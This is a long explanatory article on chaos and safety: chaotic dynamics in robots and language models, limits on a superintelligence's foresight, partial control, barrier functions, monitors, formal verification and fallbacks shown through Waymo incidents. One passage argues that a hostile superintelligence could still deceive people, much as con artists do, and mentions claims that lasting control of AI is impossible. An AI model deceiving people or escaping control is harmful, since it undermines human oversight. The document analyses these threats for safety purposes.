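Training can reduce the chaos. The researchers added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training that discouraged movements whose predicted outcomes spread apart. For the standing walker, the largest exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065 per step. By the horizon formula, an error would take about 141 steps to grow ten-thousandfold, up from 55. But the penalty eliminated chaos only in the point-moving task, one of seven, and the exponent rose slightly in another. The experiments were all in simulation, with three training runs per method and task, so they don't establish how common chaos is in real robots.

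### Chaos in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model scores every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Small differences can arise because computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order in which they add numbers.

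In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied these rounding errors in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and recorded the numbers the model computes just before it scores the next token. The smallest changes had no effect, because rounding erased them. Somewhat larger changes caused rounding errors that affected the recorded numbers far more than the original change did. With still larger changes, the recorded numbers mostly reflected the change itself.

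In an experiment that altered a prompt in a series of tiny steps, most steps left the output unchanged, so the median ratio of output change to input change was exactly zero. The mean ratio ran from hundreds of thousands to millions because a few steps made the output jump suddenly. These jumps were small in absolute terms, but dividing them by a minuscule input change produced an enormous ratio. More precise arithmetic changed where the jumps occurred but did not eliminate them.

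A jump affects the text only if it changes which token the software picks. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is" and altered its internal representation until the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. They then varied the representation on a grid with a spacing of 10⁻¹⁰, and the top-scoring token differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time. This result is weak evidence about ordinary prompts, because it doesn't show how often their leading tokens come that close to a tie. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding errors explain many failures in systems of several cooperating models, but they tested only single models.

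One changed token can change much of the text that follows, because the model reads it when choosing every later token. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied this effect in a small reasoning model that always picked the highest-scoring token. They slightly changed the prompt's internal representation and compared the resulting texts. In about 90% of pairs, the texts were identical at first, and the internal difference sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts rapidly diverged until the distance between them levelled off.

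The researchers also limited how many previous tokens the model could use. With a very short window, the texts diverged almost immediately. With a medium window, they never diverged, because identical new tokens filled the window before the altered prompt could change which token the model chose. With a long window, the prompt stayed in the window and the texts diverged later.

This resembles chaos, but the sudden jumps don't fit a steady exponential rate, and Jaca and colleagues could not get a robust estimate of the exponent. Farid, reviewing about 200 papers in November 2026, states that the exponent for text generation "has not been measured". The concept is also awkward to apply to text because the state of the system is everything written so far, which grows with each token and never returns to an earlier value. Most chatbots also pick tokens partly at random, so two texts can differ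 even if they start from the same state.

Researchers can measure an exponent if they change the system. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) changed it so that the text no longer grows and the model no longer chooses a single token. After a fixed prompt, the model receives an average of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and its output determines the next average. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, depending on the settings. For one model, 30% of the settings in a selected region met the test for chaos. Jones ran 192 such cases for 100,000 steps, and 49 eventually settled into a repeating pattern, so some of the apparent chaos was temporary.

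The loop also shows how chaos can make a computation impossible to repeat. Jones ran the smallest model twice with the same inputs, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in 7 of 192 repeating ones. If ordinary chatbots behaved like this, investigators might be unable to reproduce an incident even with the exact prompt, but Jones stresses that ordinary text generation is a different system.

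The same paper describes a way to tell real chaos from numerical noise. A true Lyapunov exponent doesn't depend on the size of the starting difference, whereas noise makes the estimate rise as that difference shrinks. The huge ratios in the rounding study come from dividing by very small steps, so they look more like noise than chaos as defined here.

In *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models* (Horváth, 2026), nine language models continued 1,000 prompts for 1,000 tokens each. The internal states of texts from different prompts first moved closer together, then stayed a roughly constant distance apart. This is compatible with chaos, even though the distances shrank at first. Under the multiply-by-ten rule, two numbers that start 0.9 apart end up about 0.33 apart on average, because 0.9 is an unusually large distance.

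Horváth found more direct evidence against chaos by swapping two tokens in prompts. A measure similar to the Lyapunov exponent was negative for these prompts, which suggests convergence. But swapping two tokens is not a tiny change, and the calculation first subtracts an estimate of the random variation. Horváth does not regard the result as a rigorous exponent. Small changes clearly can lead to very different texts, but it is still unknown whether ordinary text generation is chaotic in the strict sense.

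### Whether chaos limits a superintelligence

The pinball calculation was part of an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Heninger argues roughly as follows:

1. In a chaotic system, an initial error grows exponentially.
2. Physics prevents anyone from reducing the initial error to zero.
3. So no intelligence, however great, can predict the system beyond a certain horizon.
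4. Without predictions, nobody can plan a strategy that works consistently.
5. So chaos limits how skilled any intelligence can be at dealing with such a system.

The first three steps hold for the idealised table. A superintelligence with better cameras might predict the ball's path for longer than a person could, but it couldn't get much past 12 bounces.

Step 4 is much weaker, and critics have attacked it in two ways. One objection is that the same reasoning would seem to rule out human planning, since people also live among chaotic systems and need predictions to make plans. Yet people have flown to the Moon and wintered in Antarctica. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly everything that is both predictable and useful, and the pinball calculation provides no evidence of that.

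A defender can fairly reply that the argument puts an upper limit on skill but doesn't make planning impossible. People may already be close to that limit on some tasks, probably including forecasting the exact weather on a date three months away. But a low limit on one kind of forecast doesn't imply a low limit on what an agent can achieve.

The other objection is that an agent can often avoid chaos or damp it. Heninger concedes that expert pinball players avoid it. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and stay away from the disks. Heninger takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill, since players have to work around it. Critics answer that working around it is itself a skill, and that the 12-bounce limit does not affect how high an expert can score, since experts would play in much the same way if the limit were 20 bounces or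 500.

Fresh measurements also reduce how far ahead a player must predict, so acting quickly can make up for a lack of precision. To predict 12 bounces in advance, a player must know the ball's position to within the width of an atom. A player who can measure and correct the ball's path after every bounce needs to predict only the next one. An error of 4 mm is small enough for that, because it grows to only 2 cm by the next disk.

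Heninger's argument still holds, but only for plans that an agent must fix in advance and then leave alone. An agent that can launch the ball but never touch it again cannot choose the twentieth bounce, however intelligent it is. The dispute thus depends on how often an agent can observe and act, which the pinball calculation leaves out. An AI system that could keep adjusting its actions would face a much looser limit than one that had to bring about a precise chain of events with a single intervention.

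Chaos is therefore a poor reason to expect people to be safe from a hostile superintelligence. Con artists can deceive people without predicting their exact thoughts a week ahead, which chaos in the brain may well make impossible. The prediction horizon also limits how well people can foresee what an AI system will do, and some writers use this unpredictability to argue that lasting control is impossible.

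### What people can still predict

Chaos rules out long-range forecasts of particular paths from imperfect measurements. Someone who knows the starting number to six decimal places can't tell whether the multiply-by-ten rule will give a number above 0.9 at step 100. Forecasts still work within the horizon, and these are often all a controller needs. A driverless taxi, for example, only has to predict where the cars at a junction will be over the next few seconds, and it can update that forecast many times a second.

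Long-run statistics can also be predictable. For almost every starting number, the multiply-by-ten rule gives a result above 0.9 in a tenth of steps. If a machine failed whenever that happened, engineers couldn't predict the date of a distant failure, but they would know the failure rate and could reject the machine. Weather forecasters use the same idea when they run a forecast from many slightly different starting states. They estimate the chance that a storm will reach the coast from the share of runs in which it does.

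Statistics are less reliable if a system has more than one long-run pattern. At 9,675 of the 49,152 settings that Jones mapped, the language-model loop could settle into either of two families of behaviour, depending on where it started. Data from a starting point that leads to one family would give a misleading picture of the other.

An unpredictable system can still stay within a bound for ever. The multiply-by-ten rule never gives a number of 1 or more, whatever the starting error, and the proof takes one line. If the machine failed only at 1 or above, it would be safe even though it is unpredictable. But a bound helps only if it excludes the harm in question. A simulated walker's movements may stay within a limited region that includes lying on the floor, so engineers would need to prove a tighter bound to show that it never falls.

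## Guarantees that hold for every case within a model

Under the rule that multiplies a number by ten and drops the digit before the decimal point, the number stays below 1 without intervention. Many other systems eventually reach harmful states if nobody intervenes. Engineers can sometimes add a controller that permanently prevents this, even though the system remains chaotic and nobody can forecast its path.

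Such a controller keeps the system in a safe set, a set of states from which it can always avoid a stated harm, given stated limits on disturbances. Let f be the rule that gives the next state, ξ a disturbance no larger than β, and u a correction no larger than U. A set S is safe if it contains no harmful state and if, for every x in S and every permitted ξ, the controller has a permitted u for which

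f(x) + ξ + u is also in S.

After one step the system is in S again, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. The condition covers every disturbance up to the limit, so nobody needs to test them one by one.

### An economy that need not crash

Das and Yorke (2018), in *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control*, work this out for a toy economy whose growth, x, runs from 0 (a severe depression) to 1. The next year's growth is

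f(x) = 1.3x if x is at most 0.7, and
f(x) = 0.91 − 3(x − 0.7) if x is above 0.7.

Growth speeds up until it passes 0.7, and then the economy overheats. A year at 0.70 is followed by a year at 0.91 and then one at 0.28. Das and Yorke count anything below 0.5 as a crash, and without control the model crashes repeatedly.

Each year a disturbance moves growth up or down by as much as 0.05. The government sees the result and can correct it by at most 0.04. It can't always cancel the disturbance, but it can still prevent every crash if growth starts in one of three intervals:

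- 0.5748 to 0.6142
- 0.7372 to 0.7543
- 0.8019 to 0.8084

Suppose growth is 0.60. The rule takes it to 0.78, and a disturbance of 0.05 raises that to 0.83. The top interval ends at 0.8084, so a correction of about 0.022 returns the economy to safety. The next year, the rule takes growth from 0.8084 to about 0.585. If a disturbance of 0.05 then lowers it to 0.535, the government needs its full correction of 0.04 to reach the bottom interval.

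In Das and Yorke's simulations, with disturbances chosen to make crashes worse, average growth was 0.59 without control. With control it was 0.72, and growth never fell below 0.57. The disturbances still largely determine which interval the economy is in each year, so its path is unpredictable, but someone who cares only about avoiding crashes doesn't need to predict it.

### Why the weaker side can win

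The correction only has to reach the nearest safe state, which often takes a much smaller change than undoing the disturbance. From anywhere in the bottom or middle interval, the rule gives a value between 0.7472 and 0.7984. The outer edges of the upper two intervals are 0.7372 and 0.8084, so this value is at least 0.01 inside them. A disturbance of 0.05 can therefore push growth at most 0.04 past an edge, which is the most the government can correct. Growth may also land between the two intervals, but that gap is less than 0.05 wide, so a safe state is never more than about 0.024 away. From the top interval, the rule gives values at least 0.01 inside the bottom one. Starting each step from a safe state thus gives the government a margin of at least 0.01, which makes up for the difference between the disturbance and its largest correction.

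Earlier methods of controlling chaos had a different aim. The best known, published in 1990, is OGY, named after the initials of its inventors, who included Yorke. A chaotic system has many repeating paths but never stays on any of them, because they are unstable. OGY picks one and holds the system to it with small adjustments, each proportional to how far the system has strayed. *Partial control of chaos* (Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán, 2018) also describes methods that don't measure the system at all and suppress chaos by varying one of its settings slightly and periodically. The paper warns that methods that perform well without disturbances can fail badly with them.

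The toy economy shows how a controller can fail by trying to hold the system to one path. Growth of 0.7525 repeats under the rule, so a government might try to keep it there. If a disturbance raises it to 0.8025, the full correction brings it back only to 0.7625. The rule triples the remaining error, and with bad luck the next two years are 0.7125 and 0.8825. The rule then gives 0.3625, and no permitted correction can prevent a crash. Under Das and Yorke's strategy, the government would have left growth at 0.8025 because that is already in the top interval.

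The safe set can disappear abruptly. If the government's limit falls below 0.04 while disturbances stay the same, the top interval shrinks, reaching a single point at about 0.0357. Below that, all three intervals vanish, because states in each interval stay safe only if they can land in the others. A government that can correct growth by 0.036 can prevent crashes for ever if it starts in the safe set, but one limited to 0.035 can't guarantee this from any starting point.

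### Finding the safe set by elimination

Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán find safe sets with a procedure they call the Sculpting Algorithm. It starts with every state that isn't itself harmful and removes those from which some permitted disturbance could push the system to where it can't reach any of the remaining states. It repeats this until there is nothing more to remove.

For the economy, the first round removes growth values above about 0.833, because a bad disturbance could cause a crash the next year. The second removes values between 0.633 and 0.729, from which growth could become too high. The third removes values below 0.568 and between 0.757 and 0.796, which could lead into the gap left by the second round. Three intervals remain, and later rounds trim them to their final size.

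The procedure also works for other chaotic systems. On the Hénon map, a standard example with two variables, Capeáns and colleagues found that corrections of 0.18 are enough against disturbances of 0.3. *A new approach of the partial control method in chaotic systems* (Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán, 2019) extended the procedure to calculate the smallest control limit that would keep each starting state within bounds. An engineer could use this to decide how strong a controller needs to be.

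The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. The computer has to check a grid of states, which for the Hénon map had 3,000 by 3,000 points, or 9 million. Adding a third variable at the same resolution would require 27 billion points. Describing the position, speed and direction of a taxi and everyone around it takes many more than three variables.

### What the guarantee assumes

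The government has to know the rule f, which is a disadvantage compared with OGY-type methods. Das and Yorke note that those methods can work on systems whose rule nobody knows.

The government must also see the effect of the disturbance before it acts, though it doesn't need to know how much of the result came from the rule and how much from the disturbance. If it had to act first, the disturbance could then move growth anywhere within a range 0.1 wide. No interval left after three rounds of elimination is that wide, so the next round would remove everything and no starting point would be safe.

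Finally, no disturbance may exceed 0.05. Suppose growth is 0.6142, at the upper edge of the bottom interval, and a disturbance of 0.06 occurs. The rule gives 0.798, the disturbance raises it to 0.858, and the full correction lowers it only to 0.818, outside the safe set. With no disturbance the next year, growth would be 0.555, and a correction of 0.02 would return it to the safe set. But disturbances no larger than 0.05 could also take growth from 0.818 to 0.545, 0.636, 0.836 and then 0.491, a crash, even if the government made the best possible correction every year.

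If disturbances of 0.06 can occur in any year, corrections of 0.04 leave no safe set, and the government needs about 0.046. A small error in the assumed limit on disturbances can therefore invalidate the guarantee, even if the proof contains no mistake.

Capeáns and colleagues count errors in the model and in measurements as disturbances, along with shocks from outside. A guarantee that depends on a limit on disturbances therefore also depends on a limit on how wrong the model can be. This is the main difficulty in using such guarantees outside the tested range, because a model is most likely to be wrong in new conditions.

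Engineers often have to base the limit on tests alone. In *Partially controlling transient chaos in the Lorenz equations*, Capeáns, Sabuco and colleagues (2018) suggest running a system many times from the same starting state, measuring how far the results spread, and repeating this from other starting states. The largest spread then determines the limit. The proof covers every disturbance up to that limit, but the limit comes from a sample, so engineers who measured only in summer have little evidence that it holds in winter.

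Adding a margin to the disturbance limit makes the limit more likely to be true, but requires a stronger controller. In the toy economy, the control needed rises by about as much as the limit does.

### Barrier functions

For a system with too many variables to check on a grid, engineers can propose a formula for a safe set and prove that it works. The formula, called a barrier function, h, is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Das and Yorke credit the mathematician Nagumo with the basic condition for systems that change continuously. Roughly, a controller can keep a system in a set forever if, at every point on the boundary, it can choose a motion that doesn't lead out of the set.

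Suppose a driverless taxi is approaching a stationary obstacle. Let v be its speed, a the strongest deceleration its brakes can produce, and d its distance from a point one metre short of the obstacle. A suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/(2a),

which is the distance that would be left over if the taxi braked fully now. Its rate of change is

dh/dt = −v − (v/a) · dv/dt.

Under full braking, dv/dt is −a, so the two terms cancel and h stays constant. A taxi that reaches the boundary and brakes fully will therefore stop a metre short of the obstacle, whatever its speed was.

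Full braking at the last moment is unpleasant for passengers, so engineers usually impose a stricter condition, such as dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant. If γ is 1 per second, the spare distance can shrink by at most 10 metres a second when it is 10 metres, and by at most 1 metre a second when it is 1 metre. At 50 km/h on dry asphalt, this condition makes the taxi start slowing about 28 metres before its stopping point, twice its full braking distance.

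A separate program, called a safety filter, can enforce the condition on learned driving software. It lets the software's commands through as long as they satisfy the condition and otherwise brakes as much as necessary. The filter's safety proof doesn't depend on how the learned software chooses its commands, so the taxi would stop in time even if the software had learned something badly wrong about parked cars.

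But the proof assumes a value for a. On dry asphalt a is about 6.9 metres per second squared, but on ice it may be 1. If the filter uses the dry value on ice, the spare distance it calculates at 50 km/h shrinks by nearly 12 metres a second even under full braking. The filter also needs d, which may come from the learned software that interprets the camera images. If that software misses a pedestrian, the filter still works correctly, but it treats the road as empty and the taxi doesn't brake.

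### Monitors that check the assumptions

A runtime monitor is a program that checks, while a system is in use, whether its behaviour or surroundings still meet stated conditions, such as the assumptions of a proof. In the toy economy, a monitor that has recorded growth of 0.6142 for one year can calculate that growth should be 0.798 the next. If it measures 0.858 before any correction, the disturbance was 0.06 and the assumed limit was wrong.

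Such a monitor avoids some problems of novelty detectors. It doesn't need examples of novel inputs, because the proof specifies what to check. It also need not raise an alarm for a bus painted like a watermelon, because the paint doesn't affect the taxi's braking.

However, a monitor may detect a broken assumption only after the system has left the safe set. The taxi's monitor could compare expected and measured deceleration, but a difference would appear only once the taxi was braking. An earlier sign is therefore valuable even if it is less exact. For example, the taxi could assume the road is icy and slow down whenever the temperature is below 3 °C. Similarly, a government that had seen no disturbance above 0.03 in fifty years would have reason to worry about one of 0.048, even though the proof still held.

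A monitor is also limited to what it measures. One that compares braking with speed can't detect that the camera software has missed a pedestrian, though an independent radar might.

### Proofs about every input to a program

Software is better suited to proof than roads or economies, because people designed the machine it runs on and wrote down what each instruction does. A programmer chooses a property, such as the program never having written past the end of a block of memory, and proves that it holds when the program starts and that each step preserves it. Programmers call such a property an invariant, and the states that satisfy it correspond to a safe set.

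Testing can't match this coverage. A 100-byte file has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible contents. Fuzz testing, a common method that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, covers a negligible fraction of them even after billions of runs.

Proofs about real programs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic and Theorem took existing fuzz tests and turned the expected results into statements to prove. For each of 239 test programs, Claude proved that it exits normally on every input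 under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

People can trust these proofs even though a language model wrote them, because a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts their length at a billion lines, which is more than anyone will read. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that nonsense from the model does no harm, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. The taxi's safety filter works the same way, with a simple, trusted program checking the output of a complicated one that nobody has to trust.

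The proofs apply to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, running one thread of a self-contained program under a modelled version of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different version of the standard C library. The proofs cover only the stated test programs, so they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

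Researchers can bring the model closer to the systems people use, but each extension adds detail and often assumptions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete run of a program on an x86 processor with the usual C library. The routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version. The proof assumes that the program runs on the specific processor in the developers' test machine, that memory requests always succeed, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It also allows the program to crash during startup, before its main part begins.

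### Bugs outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment that tested how useful such a proof is in practice. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing any compressed data under 1 gigabyte returns the original. The programmer kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation and had a Claude agent attack the code. In about 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

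It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads ZIP archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything. The header of a 156-byte file could give the size of its data as several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The other was a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language the agents had used. Proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime works correctly, so the error could affect other verified programs too.

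The result is impressive for the verified code, and fuzzing alone could not have given the same assurance. It also suggests looking for failures in the parts a proof doesn't cover and in what it assumes. Even a true theorem can be less useful than it appears. For example, the theorem that decompression returns the original data would hold for a program whose compressor and decompressor both left data unchanged.

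Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing the model and its assumptions. They still regard AI-written proofs as an excellent way to find bugs, because trying to state exactly what a program should do often exposes its mistakes. Keles is also very optimistic about the method, but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified", so it would help a buyer to ask for the theorem and the list of assumptions.

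### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. Such a guarantee needs a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

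To guard against wrong assumptions, the world model in the proposal should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. Das and Yorke's limit of 0.05 is a small example, since it allows every pattern of disturbances up to that size, including many that would never occur. The world model doesn't have to describe everything. Engineers who can't decide between several models can require the guarantee to hold in all of them.

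This kind of caution can make a system less useful. Suppose the taxi's engineers don't know whether a road is dry or icy, and require the taxi to stop within 14 metres either way. It could drive at 50 km/h on dry asphalt, but the guarantee for ice would limit it to about 19 km/h all year. If the engineers instead assign probabilities to the two conditions, they can allow a higher speed, but the guarantee then depends on how accurately they estimate how often the road is icy.

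A more basic objection is that a proof can't establish that its own world model is right. Even when the calculated risk is zero, the calculation could be badly wrong. A defender can answer that every method of assurance relies on some model, and that a formal one at least makes its assumptions explicit, so critics can find and challenge them. So the proof helps most where people can check the assumptions independently, as they can with assumptions about a processor's instructions.

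The specification may be an even bigger obstacle. Given a model of the processor, "exits without a memory error" takes a few lines to define, but "does not manipulate the user" has no agreed definition. Verifying it would also require a world model that predicts how people respond to what they read, and nobody has anything close to that for a general chatbot.

The verifier requires much less work than it did in 2024, as the software proofs show, but the other two components have seen no comparable breakthrough. This favours a narrower use of the idea, in which engineers let the AI system write a program or a plan and accept it only with a proof that a checker approves. They don't try to prove anything about the system itself. Claude's libraries and the filter on the taxi's commands both fit this pattern. It works when people can define in advance what makes the output safe, as they can for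 a compression program or a braking command but so far not for a conversation.

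## Fallback, recovery and limiting harm when the model fails

A safety proof guarantees nothing once one of its assumptions is false, and nobody can list every way an assumption could fail. But people and machines can often limit harm without knowing its cause. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a tank is too high, whether the reason is a fire or a blocked pipe. Its designer had to foresee high pressure, which is much easier than foreseeing everything that could cause it.

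### Stopping, carrying on and recovering

A fallback state is a condition, chosen to limit harm, that a system moves to when it can no longer work normally. For a driverless taxi, this usually means stopping, preferably at the kerb. A system is fail-safe if a failure puts it into such a state. Train brakes are a classic example. Air pressure holds them off, so a burst hose applies them.

A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a failure. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational, so they have several computers, and if one breaks down the others take over. Graceful degradation means a system loses performance gradually instead of all at once. A driverless taxi that has lost one camera might finish its trip at 30 km/h and then refuse new passengers.

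Designers build fail-safe responses in beforehand, so they have to foresee the failure or at least its effects. Resilience is the ability to absorb an unforeseen disturbance and recover from it, and it usually depends on an organisation as well as a machine. A driverless taxi that parks itself after a fault is fail-safe, but the firm running it is not very resilient if it takes two days to collect the car.

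Whether a fallback state is safe depends on the circumstances. In the chemical reactor Leveson describes, leaving every control unchanged would have been harmless at most times, but it was disastrous when the reaction had just begun to heat up. A stopped taxi is harmless in a parking bay but dangerous on a railway line.

### The time available

A response also has to come soon enough. Counting from the moment the trouble begins,

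time to detect + time to act < time to harm,

where the time to act runs until the response takes effect, and the time to harm runs until the harm happens or becomes unavoidable.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres in front of a taxi travelling at 50 km/h on dry asphalt. Full braking takes 14 metres, so the taxi must start braking within 16 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to avoid a collision. If the software needs 0.5 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and the brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond, the taxi stops with about 5 metres to spare. On ice, full braking takes 98 metres, so the taxi couldn't stop in time even if the software and brakes responded instantly. It would have to have been travelling more slowly when the pedestrian appeared.

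An aircraft can't stop in mid-flight, so its fallback is to keep flying until it can land. Twin-engined airliners cross oceans under rules that limit their distance from the nearest suitable airport, often to three hours' flying on one engine. Reaching safety can therefore take three hours, and whatever the aircraft needs on the way must last at least that long. Fire suppression in the cargo hold, for example, must last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes.

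Some emergencies allow far less time. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 just after it left New York. About three and a half minutes later, the crew landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. American investigators then had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. Some who turned back immediately reached a runway. Another pilot crashed after first waiting 35 seconds, to allow for recognising the problem and deciding what to do.

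For a software agent that can send money or delete files, the time to harm may be close to zero. Suppose an agent sends 20 wrong payments a minute and its owner notices after ten minutes. By then 200 payments have gone out, and shutting the agent down doesn't reverse them. But if the bank holds every payment for a day, the owner can cancel all 200. The hold lengthens the time to harm without speeding up detection or shutdown. A recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days has the same effect.

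Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause damage, for instance if it has deleted records from one database but not yet copied them to another. Many databases avoid this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect either all at once or not at all.

### A thousand taxis and a power cut

Several incidents have tested how well stopping works as a fallback for Waymo's robotaxis. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, or 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Waymo was running about 1,000 robotaxis in the city at the time (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

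Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, and sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers stayed where they were, on streets already jammed.

A single dark traffic light was therefore a situation Waymo had designed for, and the company says asking for confirmation had worked in smaller power cuts. The new condition was the number of cars that needed help at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 remote workers can each answer one request a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, cars get an answer almost immediately. If 50 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new request will wait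 nearly 7 minutes. Tests with one car, or even a hundred, could easily fail to reveal this backlog.

Waymo's cars stalled 1,593 times during the December power outage in San Francisco, according to company data cited by The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* specifies that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. Press reports often describe these as 1,500 stalled cars, but Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, so some must have stopped more than once.

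Stopping probably kept the passengers safe, but it endangered other people. Some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a city emergency dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for emergency services. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". That is consistent with the city's figures, but even one 40-minute ambulance delay can be fatal.

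Waymo also had a fallback for the whole fleet. It suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Mission Local (2025) reports that Waymo announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m. This was better than having cars wait at junctions, but it came after the streets had jammed. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also changed how it staffs major incidents, though its representatives couldn't give the number of extra staff at a hearing in March.

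### Slowing down for a flood, then stopping for one

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. The car had detected the water but responded wrongly, so a better detector would not have prevented the loss.

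The same day, Waymo restricted its service at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood, and it soon recalled 3,791 cars. The restriction worked only where someone expected flooding. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that on 20 May another empty car drove onto a flooded road during storms in Atlanta, and that Waymo halted service in five cities.

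San Francisco flooded on 18 November. Waymo says it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the trouble started, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. This was sensible because a smaller fleet would have helped with almost any problem the storm caused. With fewer cars on the road, fewer can get stuck and fewer need help from remote staff at once.

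Waymo's safeguards did not prevent disruption. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped at about 10:20 a.m. in front of water gushing from a manhole, in one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere in the city reported spending an hour and a half in a car that pulled over more than ten times, and no longer being able to reach customer support. Waymo paused the whole service at around 11 a.m.

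Waymo can hardly have been surprised by floods after April. The cars apparently had more trouble deciding which lane was passable, or finding a better place to wait. Stopping in front of the water was still better than driving into it. Some human drivers did worse that morning, and firefighters had to rescue two people stranded in their cars. But the people queueing on Oak Street would have been better off if the taxi had stayed in its depot.

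ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped all its Bay Area taxis before the next storm, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, citing the forecast, unusually high tides and official warnings, and that the mayor thanked the company. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo had also paused the service at Christmas 2025 after a flash flood warning.

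### When the fallback never starts

Waymo's other recall in 2026 concerned cars that didn't stop or slow down. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had introduced countermeasures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June.

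Roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving, and the highway authorities had planned the Phoenix closures. Waymo's filing doesn't list the company's earlier tests, but they had not made the cars reliable at closures. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If the software doesn't recognise a problem, the time to detect it has no limit, and even a good fallback state is useless.

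Stopping would also have been a difficult choice, because a car that stops in a live freeway lane may be hit from behind, while one that continues at speed through a construction zone may hit a worker. Waymo's updated software slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, a response mild enough that some false alarms are acceptable. Waymo installed the update on every affected car between 16 and 29 June, which would be unusually fast for an ordinary recall.

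The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The state noted that the Burlingame incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo points out that there were no injuries or collisions. It also took its cars off freeways in its other markets, where California has no authority.

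### Hollnagel and Woods

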